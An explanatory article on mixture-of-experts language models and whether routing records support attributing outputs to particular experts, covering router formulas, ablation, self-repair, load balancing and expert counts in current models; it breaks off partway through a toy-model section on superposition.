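# Mixture-of-experts models and tracing outputs to parts of a neural network

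## Sections of a network and what it means to attribute an output to one

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers contain many small networks side by side, called experts, and only a few of them run on each piece of input. A small learned function, the router, scores the experts and selects the ones that run. Engineers adopted the design to save computation, since a model can have a very large number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and use only a fraction of them at each step. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as the de facto standard for recent large language models.

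Routing leaves a record of which experts ran on which input. A dense network has no comparable record because all its parameters process every input. Attribution means crediting part of an output to a particular input or component, but the word can stand for several different claims. Whether the routing record supports attributing an answer to the experts that ran depends on which claim is meant.

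### The transformer and its residual stream

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The second part, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately, and it is the part that MoE models divide. In its classic form it consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by the result.

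Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each one adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, from which every layer reads and to which every layer writes. Written out for a whole network, as in the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the final vector is a plain sum:

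final vector = token embedding + Σ over layers (attention output + feed-forward output)

The model normalises this vector, which mainly means rescaling it to a standard size, and compares it with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, or logit, and the logits determine the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Because the final vector is built by addition, we can meaningfully ask how much of it came from one component.

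### Why dense networks are hard to trace

A dense feed-forward network's output is also a sum of parts, its neurons' output vectors, and this sum is as exact as the one over layers. But the neurons are very numerous and seldom have a single meaning. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer network, according to the 2021 framework, the layers so far contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

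Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. An investigator who knows that this neuron was active learns very little about what the network was computing.

The leading explanation is superposition. A network may represent more features (properties of the input, usually taken to be directions in its activations) than it has dimensions, by letting the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with three colours and two neurons. Red gets the vector (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. A colour made of amounts r, g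 and b is represented by the sum of the three vectors, weighted by those amounts. The first neuron then has the value r − g/2 − b/2, so it responds to all three colours rather than to a single one.

Because of this crowding, some different colours get the same representation. A dark red with r = 1/3 and g = b = 0 comes out as (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon pink with r = 1 and g = b = 2/3, so no later layer could tell them apart. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours ever occur together, which is why superposition helps only when features are sparse, that is, rarely active. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in small trained networks. A network with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important when all five were constantly active. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored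 all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. The practical difficulty is the same whether or not the hypothesis is true. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. These features are often cleaner units than neurons, but they only approximate the original activations, and researchers have to train an autoencoder for each place in the network they study.

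### The MoE layer as a sum over experts

In an MoE layer the division is part of the computation itself. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) sets out the procedure in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The layer normalises the token's vector, and the router multiplies the result x by a small matrix to get one score for each expert. It keeps the k highest scores (four, in this model) and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. The selected experts run on x, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to the residual stream:

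y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output vector of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its routing weight. A softmax converts the selected experts' scores into weights. If expert i is selected and has score sᵢ, its weight is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all selected experts j.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, whose scores for some token are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the router selects the top two. A and B run, and a softmax over their two scores gives them weights of e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and e¹/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.27. Mixtral, an early open MoE model that runs two of eight experts, uses this rule, according to *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). Other models apply the softmax to all the experts' scores before selecting. That would give A and B weights of about 0.61 and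 0.22, which don't add up to 1 but have the same ratio.

The formula splits the layer's output exactly into one term per selected expert, and unselected experts contribute zero. A shared expert, which runs on every token, adds another term if the model has one. In the sum for the whole network, these terms account for everything the MoE layers add to it. A model with 40 such layers and eight running experts in each has 320 expert terms for a token, far fewer than the number of neurons in a dense network of similar size.

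Although the sum divides exactly into terms, those terms are not independent. The input x already contains what every earlier layer added, so an expert's output partly reflects those layers. The routing weights are also relative, so A's weight in the example would fall if B's score rose, even if nothing in A changed.

### What it can mean to credit an expert

Someone who credits an expert with an output may mean that the router selected it, that it wrote a large vector, that its vector favoured the token the model produced, or that the output would have been different without it. Even in the four-expert example, some of these claims are true of an expert while others are false.

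Selection is the easiest to establish, since it only requires reading the router's choice, but it is also the weakest. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, note that selection gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, but the expert may still output a vector close to zero. Selected experts also don't always respond more strongly than unselected ones. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compares the two groups on the same tokens in models whose experts each have two input matrices, "gate" and "up", by measuring the size of the signals from each matrix. In OLMoE, an open research model, selected experts had larger signals from both matrices in every layer. In a Qwen model, their gate signals were larger, but their up signals were slightly smaller on average. In a DeepSeek model, the gate difference was small and varied from layer to layer.

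The size of an expert's contribution is the length of the vector it adds to the stream, gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖. Suppose A's output has length 0.5 and B's has length 3.0. A contributes 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.37 and B contributes 0.27 × 3.0 ≈ 0.81. Ranking the experts by routing weight alone would put A first, even though B contributes more than twice as much.

Much of the work on this measure comes from engineers who want to prune experts (delete them to save memory). Lasby and colleagues rank experts by the product's average over the tokens each expert runs on. In *KEEP*, Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026) consider selection frequency and router weight poor indicators of contribution on their own, and apply the same product to three current models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Within a single prompt, the top quarter of a layer's experts accounted for 84–94% of the total. A list of every expert that ran would therefore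 include many that added little to the layer's output.

Size also has weaknesses as a measure. *TENP* (2026) notes that an expert that merely copies its input can score highly, although it adds no new direction to the stream. *FN-Prune* (2026) argues that the product measures an expert in isolation, while the next block reads the stream only after normalisation. A vector of length 0.81 changes a stream of length 2 considerably but barely affects a stream of length 200.

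A large vector may also point somewhere irrelevant to the token in question. Direct logit attribution measures how far it points towards a given next token t:

direct effect on t = LN(gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)) · uₜ

Here uₜ is the stored vector the model uses to score token t, the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results, and LN is the final normalisation. Normalisation is not linear, so Herbst and colleagues replace it with a linear approximation around the actual final state, which makes the effects of different components approximately additive. For simplicity, suppose that A and B sit in the last layer, that normalisation changes nothing, and that uₜ has length 1. Suppose also that A's output aligns closely with uₜ (a cosine of 0.9) and B's hardly at all (0.1).

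| Expert | Router score | Routing weight | Output length | Contribution size | Cosine with uₜ | Direct effect on t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.27 | 3.0 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.5 | not selected | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| D | −1.0 | not selected | – | 0 | – | 0 |

The order has reversed again: A, with the smaller vector, did four times as much for the token.

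A positive direct effect on t doesn't always make t more likely, because probabilities depend on differences between logits. If A's vector raised t by 0.33 but a rival token by 0.5, it would have made t less likely. The method also covers only the direct path from an expert to the output. Later layers may turn an early expert's vector into the answer even if that vector doesn't resemble the answer. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) note in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the readout degrades with distance from the output.

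### Removing the expert

Selection, size and direct effect all describe a single ordinary run of the model. The claim that the output would have been different without the expert concerns a run that did not happen, and testing it requires an intervention. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, relate this to the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations in observed data from the effects of deliberate changes. Their test is an ablation. They set one expert's output to zero at one token, let the rest of the network run, and record the change in loss:

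Δℒᵢ = ℒ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ − ℒ, where ℒ = −log p(the actual next token)

A positive value means that the model predicted the next token less well without the expert. If the token's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss would rise by about 0.22. The model might still produce the same token, so "the output would have been different" can mean a changed probability or a changed token, and the second is the stricter test. Engmann and colleagues also record how far removing the expert moves the layer's output, which they call the gap norm. When the other experts' weights stay fixed, this equals the contribution size, gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖. The loss change shows whether that movement affected the prediction.

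The same expert can look helpful or harmful at the same token, depending on what the experimenter puts in its place. In the example, zeroing B leaves A's weight at 0.73 and lowers the score of token t by 0.08, which is exactly B's direct effect. If the experimenter instead rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, A's weight rises to 1, its effect on t grows from 0.33 to 0.45, and the score of t ends up 0.04 higher than it was with B present. The experimenter could also let the router replace B with C, which gives A and C weights of about 0.82 and 0.18. The result then depends on an expert that had never run on this token.

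Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, prove more generally that when the remaining weights are rescaled after a removal, no rule based only on the experts' weights and the sizes of their outputs can always identify the least harmful expert to remove. Take three experts with equal weights whose outputs are the numbers 8, 3 and 10. Their average is 7, and removing the first expert changes it least, by 1/2. If the third output is −10 instead, the average is 1/3, and removing the second expert changes it least. The weights and sizes are the same in both cases, so such a rule could not get both right. The effect of a removal also depends on how the outputs combine. For the same reason, the effect of removing several experts is not the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. If two experts do the same job, removing either may do little harm, while removing both does much more.

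Attribution is also harder because later layers can respond to an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes a component's direct effect on the output from its total effect, which includes everything that changes downstream, and shows that ablation measures the total effect. The two often differ. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's score. Ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Relying on ablation alone would therefore underrate what the head did in the normal run, while relying on direct attribution would overrate how much the answer depended on it.

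Ahmad and colleagues argue that the units behind self-repair were already counteracting the key neurons before ablation, which only removes the signal they counteract. On a true-or-false task in four dense models, they gradually varied the signal in one or two key neurons instead of deleting it. A setting of +1 left the signal alone, 0 removed the part that distinguishes true from false, and −1 replaced it with the signal from the opposite case. Between −1 and +1, the contribution of most later units changed linearly. Of 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those counteracted the key neurons.

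On this account, the common kinds of ablation (setting a component to zero, to its average value, or to its value on some unrelated text) are the same intervention at different strengths, which would explain why they can give different answers. Neither the task nor the models included MoE routing, which gives the network another way to adjust. A change in the stream changes the router scores in later layers, so different experts may run.

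Ablation is still a useful test because it is the only one of the four that gives evidence about what the output depended on. But if ablating an expert changes the loss only slightly, the expert may have contributed nothing, or other components may be able to replace its contribution. Direct attribution helps to tell these cases apart.

### Attribution to a part and attribution to training data

All four claims concern a trained model on a particular run. Researchers also study which training examples made a model behave as it does, and this can give a quite different answer. For example, an expert might contribute most to the model's choice of a word even though nobody knows which training documents led it to do so.

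Training-data attribution works by estimating what would change if the data changed. The most direct method is to retrain the model without an example and compare. That is far too expensive to repeat for every document, so researchers approximate. Influence functions estimate how the output would shift if one example counted slightly more in training. Another method, TracIn, follows the training steps themselves. As Barez and colleagues derive it, one step on a training example z, with step size η, changes the loss on a test example by roughly

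−η × (gradient of the test loss) · (gradient of the loss on z)

A gradient lists how the loss responds to each parameter. If the gradients for a training example z and a test example point in similar directions, training on z improves the test prediction. TracIn adds up the dot products of these gradients over saved checkpoints of the training run. The examples that score highly need not resemble the output. Barez and colleagues show an English-to-Chinese translation about playing frisbee with a dog, for which one influential document is a bilingual passage about an entertainer's film and music career. Presumably the passage was influential because it paired the two languages. The estimates are rough because approximation errors build up over training and repeated runs on the same data give different results.

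In an MoE model, routing links the two kinds of attribution. An expert that does not run on a training token does not affect the loss there, so the token's gradient for that expert's parameters is zero. The TracIn product can be split by parameter, and an expert's share can be nonzero only if the expert ran on both the training text and the test text. Routing during training therefore limits which data could have shaped an expert directly. Other data can still affect the expert indirectly, because the attention layers and embeddings learn from all the data and produce the vectors that every expert takes as input.

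## How current models divide their parameters and route tokens

### From competing networks to fine-grained experts

Researchers first built mixtures of experts to get specialisation, not to save computation. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton noted that a single network learns several subtasks slowly because progress on one disturbs the others. They instead trained several small networks, the experts, alongside a gating network. Every expert ran on every input, and the gating network set how much each one counted. The researchers tested the system on telling vowels apart.

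The way Jacobs and colleagues measured error matters for attribution. Suppose the correct output is d, expert i produces oᵢ, and the gate gives it the proportion pᵢ. Training on the error of the blended output, ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖², teaches each expert to correct whatever error the others leave, so many experts end up involved in every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert with the target separately, in the simplest version as Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖², so an expert has to be right by itself. If the target is 10 and two equally weighted experts produce 4 and 16, the blended error is zero but the separate error is 36.

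The MoE layers in today's language models add their experts' outputs and learn from the error of the final prediction. This is much closer to the blended arrangement, and it does not require any one expert's output to be meaningful without the others.

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, turned the focus towards saving computation. It placed up to thousands of experts between the layers of a recurrent language model and ran only a few of them on each token. The largest model had 137 billion parameters. The router tended to send tokens to the same few experts, a problem that has shaped later designs. Those experts then received more training, improved, and were sent still more tokens.

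In *Switch Transformers* (2021), William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer simplified the scheme to one expert per token and built a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Each expert could take only a fixed number of tokens from a batch, and any extra tokens skipped the layer. The router's choice of expert for a token therefore did not prove that the expert had processed it.

Damai Dai and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek made two further changes in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024). First, they split each expert into smaller ones and selected proportionally more of them. For example, a layer that had 16 experts and ran 2 could instead have 64 experts, each a quarter of the size, and run 8 with the same amount of computation. This raises the number of possible selections from 120 to about 4.4 billion, and they hoped each small expert would hold more focused knowledge. Second, they added shared experts,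 which run on every token. They argued that without shared experts, many experts would each have to learn the same common knowledge.

### Expert counts in current models

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese-language survey, describes the most common design of 2026 as top-k routing over fine-grained experts, with optional shared experts.

| Model | Routed experts per MoE layer | Selected per token | Share selected | Shared experts | Possible sets per layer |
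|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% | 0 | 28 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 | 4.4 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 0 | 35,960 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 3.1% | 0 | 10.7 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 0 | 1.4 trillion |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 1 | 1.4 trillion |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 1 | 410 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 1 | 4.3 trillion |
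| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 2 | 7 × 10³³ |

The figures for DeepSeek's newest model come from its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The company released an updated version in October 2026, and vLLM's guide to running it, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, lists the same expert counts. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. According to its report, *Kimi K3* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token.

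Names such as "8x7B" can mislead. Deng (2026) points out in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* that Mixtral is one transformer, not eight models of 7 billion parameters each. Each layer has eight separate feed-forward networks but only one set of its other parameters, so the total is about 47 billion parameters rather than 56 billion. Each layer also has its own experts, so expert 7 in one layer is unrelated to expert 7 in the next. K3 has 82,432 separate routed experts across its 92 MoE layers.

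According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a commentary on K3's predecessor, Moonshot found that increasing the total number of experts while keeping computation fixed consistently lowered the loss on held-out text. K2 was therefore given 384 experts, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, though both models select 8 for each token.

The last column of the table counts the ways of choosing k experts from n:

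n! / (k! (n − k)!)

In each layer, Mixtral's router can choose from (8 × 7)/2 = 28 pairs of experts. An investigator could collect millions of tokens for each pair and compare them. That would not work for the newer models. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, or about ten for each possible set of experts in a layer if the sets were equally common. K3 has so many possible sets that almost none of them can ever have occurred. Anyone studying such a model has to look at experts one at a time or group similar sets together. The number of possible sets is also only an upper limit on how many a router uses, which may be a small fraction of them.

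Developers disagree about shared experts, which run on every token. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested one for *OLMoE* (2024) and left it out because the model did slightly worse with it. A shared expert leaves the router one fewer expert to choose for each token. With 32 experts and 4 running per token, making one of them shared cuts the number of possible combinations from 35,960 to 4,495.

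### The load-balancing loss

Left alone, a router may collapse onto a few experts, as Shazeer and colleagues found. The usual countermeasure is an extra term in the training loss. In the form from *Switch Transformers*, for a layer with n experts, it is

L = α n Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router sent to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gave to expert i, and α is a small constant that sets the strength of the pressure. Ignore α and take four experts with one selected per token. If the router is perfectly balanced, every fᵢ and every Pᵢ is 1/4, and the loss is

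4 × (4 × 1/4 × 1/4) = 1

If the router has collapsed and sends every token to the first expert with probability 1, the loss is 4 × (1 × 1) = 4. An intermediate router might send 70% of tokens to the first expert and 10% to each of the others, with average probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Its loss is 4 × (0.42 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.84.

Counting selections is not differentiable, so the training signal passes only through the probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to Pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ, so training puts the most downward pressure on the probabilities of the busiest experts.

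A low value does not show whether the experts have specialised. Four experts score 1 if each handles one subject and the batch contains equal amounts of all four subjects, but they also score 1 if they receive tokens at random.

The load-balancing loss can depend heavily on the size of the batch over which the trainer computes it. Suppose a batch holds one document of code and one of poetry, equally long, and the router confidently splits the code evenly between experts A and B and the poetry between C and D. Over the whole batch, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, and the loss is 1. Over the code document alone, the fractions are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the loss is 4 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 2. Computing the loss per document therefore penalizes this division of labour, and to avoid the penalty the router would have to send code to the poetry experts as well.

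Zihan Qiu and colleagues showed in *Demons in the Detail* (2025) that this was happening in practice. Common training software computed the loss on the few sequences held by each group of processors. When Qiu and colleagues computed it over the whole batch instead, the models performed better and the experts specialised more visibly by domain. The 2026 survey lists balancing over the whole batch as one of the two standard options. The research model EMO goes further by tying the choice of experts to the document.

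If the experts in an older model don't specialize by subject, the balancing rule may be part of the reason, so we can't conclude from such a model that routing cannot follow subject matter.

### Softmax scores and sigmoid scores with a bias

Mixtral, gpt-oss and the Qwen3 models use softmax top-k routing, in which a softmax turns the router's scores into weights.

DeepSeek-V3 introduced a different arrangement, and K3 has a version of it. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running K3 efficiently, sets out the steps:

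1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get 896 raw scores.
2. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns each raw score s into a number between 0 and 1, independently of the others.
3. The router adds to each result a correction bias that belongs to the expert and does not depend on the token.
4. It selects the 16 experts with the highest sums.
5. It drops the biases again and divides the selected experts' sigmoid scores by their total to get the routing weights.

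During training, the system balances the experts' use by slightly lowering the bias of an overused expert and raising that of an underused one. DeepSeek set the speed of this adjustment to 0.001 for V4.1-Flash. With these adjustments, the training loss needs no large extra term for balancing, although DeepSeek keeps a very weak one to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

The four experts in the earlier example, with raw scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, have sigmoid scores of 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27, so without biases the router would select A and B. If B has been overused and has a bias of −0.15, its score plus bias is 0.58, and the router selects C instead, with 0.62. The weights are then 0.88/1.50 ≈ 0.59 for A and 0.41 for C. The bias stays in the finished model, so C runs on this token partly because B was overused on other tokens during training. A record that lists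 only the selected experts doesn't show this, but someone with the model's weights can recompute the scores and see which selections depended on the bias.

Routing weights are not comparable between router types either. With no biases, the sigmoid version gives A and B weights of 0.55 and 0.45, while a softmax gave them 0.73 and 0.27. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the preceding series, replaces the sigmoid with the square root of ln(1 + eˢ), which would give 0.56 and 0.44 after the same division. An expert with a weight of 0.45 in one model may therefore have matched much less well than an expert with the same weight in another.

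V4.1-Flash processes both images and text, with a separate set of biases for each kind of token. According to vLLM's guide, this stops image and text tokens from competing for the same experts. However, the model still routes both kinds to the same pool of 384 experts, and the system adjusts each set of biases towards an even load. An expert that took only images would be overused on image tokens and unused on text, so both adjustments would work against that specialisation. Balancing the combined load would have allowed it. The reported benefits are stable training and even use of experts within each kind of data, which is a different goal from making experts easy to interpret.

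### Routing by token identity and by the expert's choice

Routing does not always depend on context. In the first several layers of the DeepSeek-V4 models, a fixed hash function assigns experts according to the token's number in the vocabulary. The token "bank" therefore gets the same experts in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The routing record for those layers gives no information beyond the text itself, and any apparent specialisation by word comes from the designers' choice of hash function.

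Hardware can also affect which experts process a token. DeepSeek-V3 limited how many machines a token's experts could be spread across, to reduce traffic between them. This meant that a well-matched expert could be excluded because it was on the wrong machine. DeepSeek removed the limit in V4, but the survey still lists such restrictions among the common features of large models.

Yanqi Zhou and colleagues had experts select tokens, instead of tokens selecting experts, in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (2022). The router still scores every pair of token and expert, but each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. With 8 tokens, 4 experts and an average of two experts per token, each expert takes 8 × 2/4 = 4 tokens. Because every expert takes the same number of tokens, training needs no balancing loss. Some tokens may get three or four experts and others none.

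Expert choice makes attribution harder because whether an expert runs on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the same sentence could be routed differently in another batch. It also causes a problem for models that generate text from left to right, because during training the selection at one position can depend on later tokens, which do not exist yet during generation. None of the models in the table uses expert choice.

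### Product keys and a million experts

An ordinary router scores every expert, so its computation grows with the number of experts. Xu Owen He's *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024) avoids this with product keys, a search method that Guillaume Lample and colleagues developed in 2019 for large memory layers. The resulting design, PEER, has 1,024² = 1,048,576 experts in a layer, each a single neuron.

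Every expert has a key, a vector that the router compares with a query computed from the token. In PEER each key consists of two halves, and each half comes from its own list of 1,024. Expert (i, j) has half i from the first list and half j from the second. The query splits in two in the same way, and the expert's score is a sum:

score(i, j) = (first half of query) · (half-key i) + (second half of query) · (half-key j)

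The search first scores the 1,024 half-keys in each of the two lists, for 2,048 comparisons in total. It then keeps the k highest-scoring half-keys from each list, adds their scores in all k² combinations, and selects the k combinations with the highest sums. With k = 16, there are 256 sums to compare. Scoring every expert directly would take 1,048,576 comparisons, 512 times as many, on vectors twice as long, so the search reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of 1,024.

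The shortcut finds the same experts as the full search, apart from ties. If half-key i is not among the best k in its list, at least k other half-keys score higher, and combining each of them with the same j gives at least k experts that score higher than (i, j). So (i, j) could not have been in the top k. For example, if k is 2 and the half-keys score 5, 2 and 1 in one list and 4, 3 and 0 in the other, the search keeps 5 and 2 from the first list and 4 and 3 from the second. The four sums are 9, 8, 6 and 5, so the experts with scores of 9 and 8 run.

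PEER makes attribution less uncertain in one respect, because a one-neuron expert always outputs the same vector, scaled up or down, whereas an expert with hundreds or thousands of neurons can do different things on different tokens. The single neuron may still have more than one meaning. The experts are also not selected independently, since 1,024 of them share each half-key and a high score for that half-key raises all their scores. Monet, a model designed to have interpretable experts, builds on a related way of composing them.

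The large developers have not adopted this approach. The 2026 survey attributes this to the overhead of fetching so many small pieces from memory, multiplying very small matrices, and running the search.

### Kimi K3's compressed experts

K3 runs its experts, of which there are 896, on a compressed vector so that they use fewer resources. The idea comes from NVIDIA's *LatentMoE* (2026), which argues that designers should judge an MoE model by accuracy per parameter as well as per unit of computation, because memory and communication are often the bottlenecks. According to *GC-MoE K3*, one matrix shrinks the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. The selected experts process this shorter vector, the layer adds their weighted outputs and normalises the total, and a second shared matrix expands the result to full width.

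The router, however, receives the full vector, so it can select an expert based on information that the compression has removed from the expert's input. A property that predicts when an expert runs is therefore not necessarily one that the expert uses.

The normalisation also complicates the exact sum over experts. Suppose two experts contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4) to the compressed total. Normalisation divides the total by its root mean square, √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.54, so the first expert's share becomes (0.85, 0). If an experimenter removes the second expert, the divisor falls to 2.12 and the first expert's share grows to (1.41, 0), although its own output has not changed. The experimenter can still split the output of an ordinary run exactly by holding the divisor at its actual value. But removing an expert in K3 also rescales the contributions of all the other selected experts, even when their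 routing weights stay fixed.

### The parts that a routing record leaves out

Nearly all these models use the same attention layers, embeddings and normalisation steps for every token. The survey mentions one exception, JetMoE, which also divides its attention layers into experts. For tracing, shared experts belong with the undivided parts, because they process every token and their presence in a record therefore cannot distinguish one input from another.

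The parts outside the routed experts have become a larger share of the parameters that run for each token, according to a rough calculation from the published dimensions. Each Mixtral expert has three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 numbers, and two experts run in each of 32 layers, so routed experts account for 11.3 billion of about 13 billion active parameters. Each K3 expert has three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072, and 16 run in each of 92 layers, so they account for 48.6 billion of 104 billion.

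| Model | Active parameters per token | In selected routed experts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13 billion | 11.3 billion | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, when generating | 16 billion | 8.5 billion | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 48.6 billion | 47% |

K3's shared experts account for another 12 billion parameters. The routed experts hold about 97% of the model's parameters, but more than half of the parameters that K3 applies to a token lie outside the experts its router selected. Parameter counts do not measure influence on an answer, and a small part of a network can be decisive.

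V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a store called Engram, which the report describes as a memory that the model accesses sparsely. As with the experts, only a small part of Engram is active at a time. The expert router does not choose that part, so a record of expert selections does not include it.

DeepSeek's V4 models also change the path from the experts to the output. They carry the residual stream as four parallel copies, and each layer mixes the copies before adding its own output. An expert's vector therefore passes through the mixing steps of all the later layers. Those steps depend on the token, and an ablation can change them. Computing an expert's direct effect on the next token requires following its vector through the mixing rather than reading the effect from a plain sum.

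Even a complete record of expert selections may cover more layers for some tokens than for others. V4.1-Flash has 20 encoder layers followed by 20 decoder layers. When it reads a prompt, it runs only the last 128 tokens through the decoder layers. Each generated token passes through all 40 layers and has 240 recorded expert selections, while most prompt tokens have 120 because they skip the decoder.

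## Theory and small models: when division separates features

If an MoE layer kept different features in different experts, it could reduce superposition, and knowing which expert ran would narrow down what the network was computing. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of its true features, so researchers have trained small models on data whose features or groups they chose.

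### A toy model with experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended the toy model of Elhage and colleagues from one network to several. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A router multiplies x by a matrix and selects the top k of E experts. Each selected expert e compresses the input to m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

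hᵉ = Wᵉx, x̂ᵉ = ReLU((Wᵉ)ᵀhᵉ + bᵉ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model multiplies each reconstruction by its routing weight and adds the results to get x′. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Column i of Wᵉ, written Wᵢᵉ, is the direction that represents feature i in expert e. Its length is close to 1 if the expert stores the feature and close to 0 if it does not.

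Suppose an expert with two dimensions stores three features as a triangle, the arrangement that represented red, green and blue earlier. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are absent, the expert recovers it exactly. If a second feature has the value 0.8 at the same time, the expert's estimates, leaving out its bias, are 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6 for the first and 0.8 − 1/2 = 0.3 for the second. These errors are called interference. An expert that stored only those two features, at right angles, would recover both.

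Feature dimensionality measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself:

Dᵢᵉ = ‖Wᵢᵉ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢᵉ · Wⱼᵉ)²

The hat means the vector is scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A stored feature scores 1 if it overlaps with no other feature, and a feature that the expert does not store scores 0. Each feature in the triangle scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three scores add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the totals came close to the number of dimensions in both dense and MoE models, so both kinds used nearly all the available space.

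The two kinds differ in how many features share the space. For a dense model, features per dimension is the sum of the squared lengths of all the directions, divided by m. A stored feature has a length of about 1, so the sum roughly counts the stored features. The triangle scores 3/2, and any value above 1 means superposition. For an MoE model, the measure averages over the experts according to their use pₑ:

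(1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

Chaudhari and colleagues call a model "more monosemantic" when it has less superposition. This is a weaker property than each neuron having one meaning. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating the feature directions can make neurons polysemantic without creating any overlap. For example, two features with the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features.

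### Twenty features and three experts

In the first comparison, the input had 20 features, each present 10% of the time, so a typical input contained two. Each feature was 30% less important than the one before. The dense model had six dimensions. The MoE had three experts with two dimensions each and ran one expert on each input. The dense model stored ten features and the MoE stored eight.

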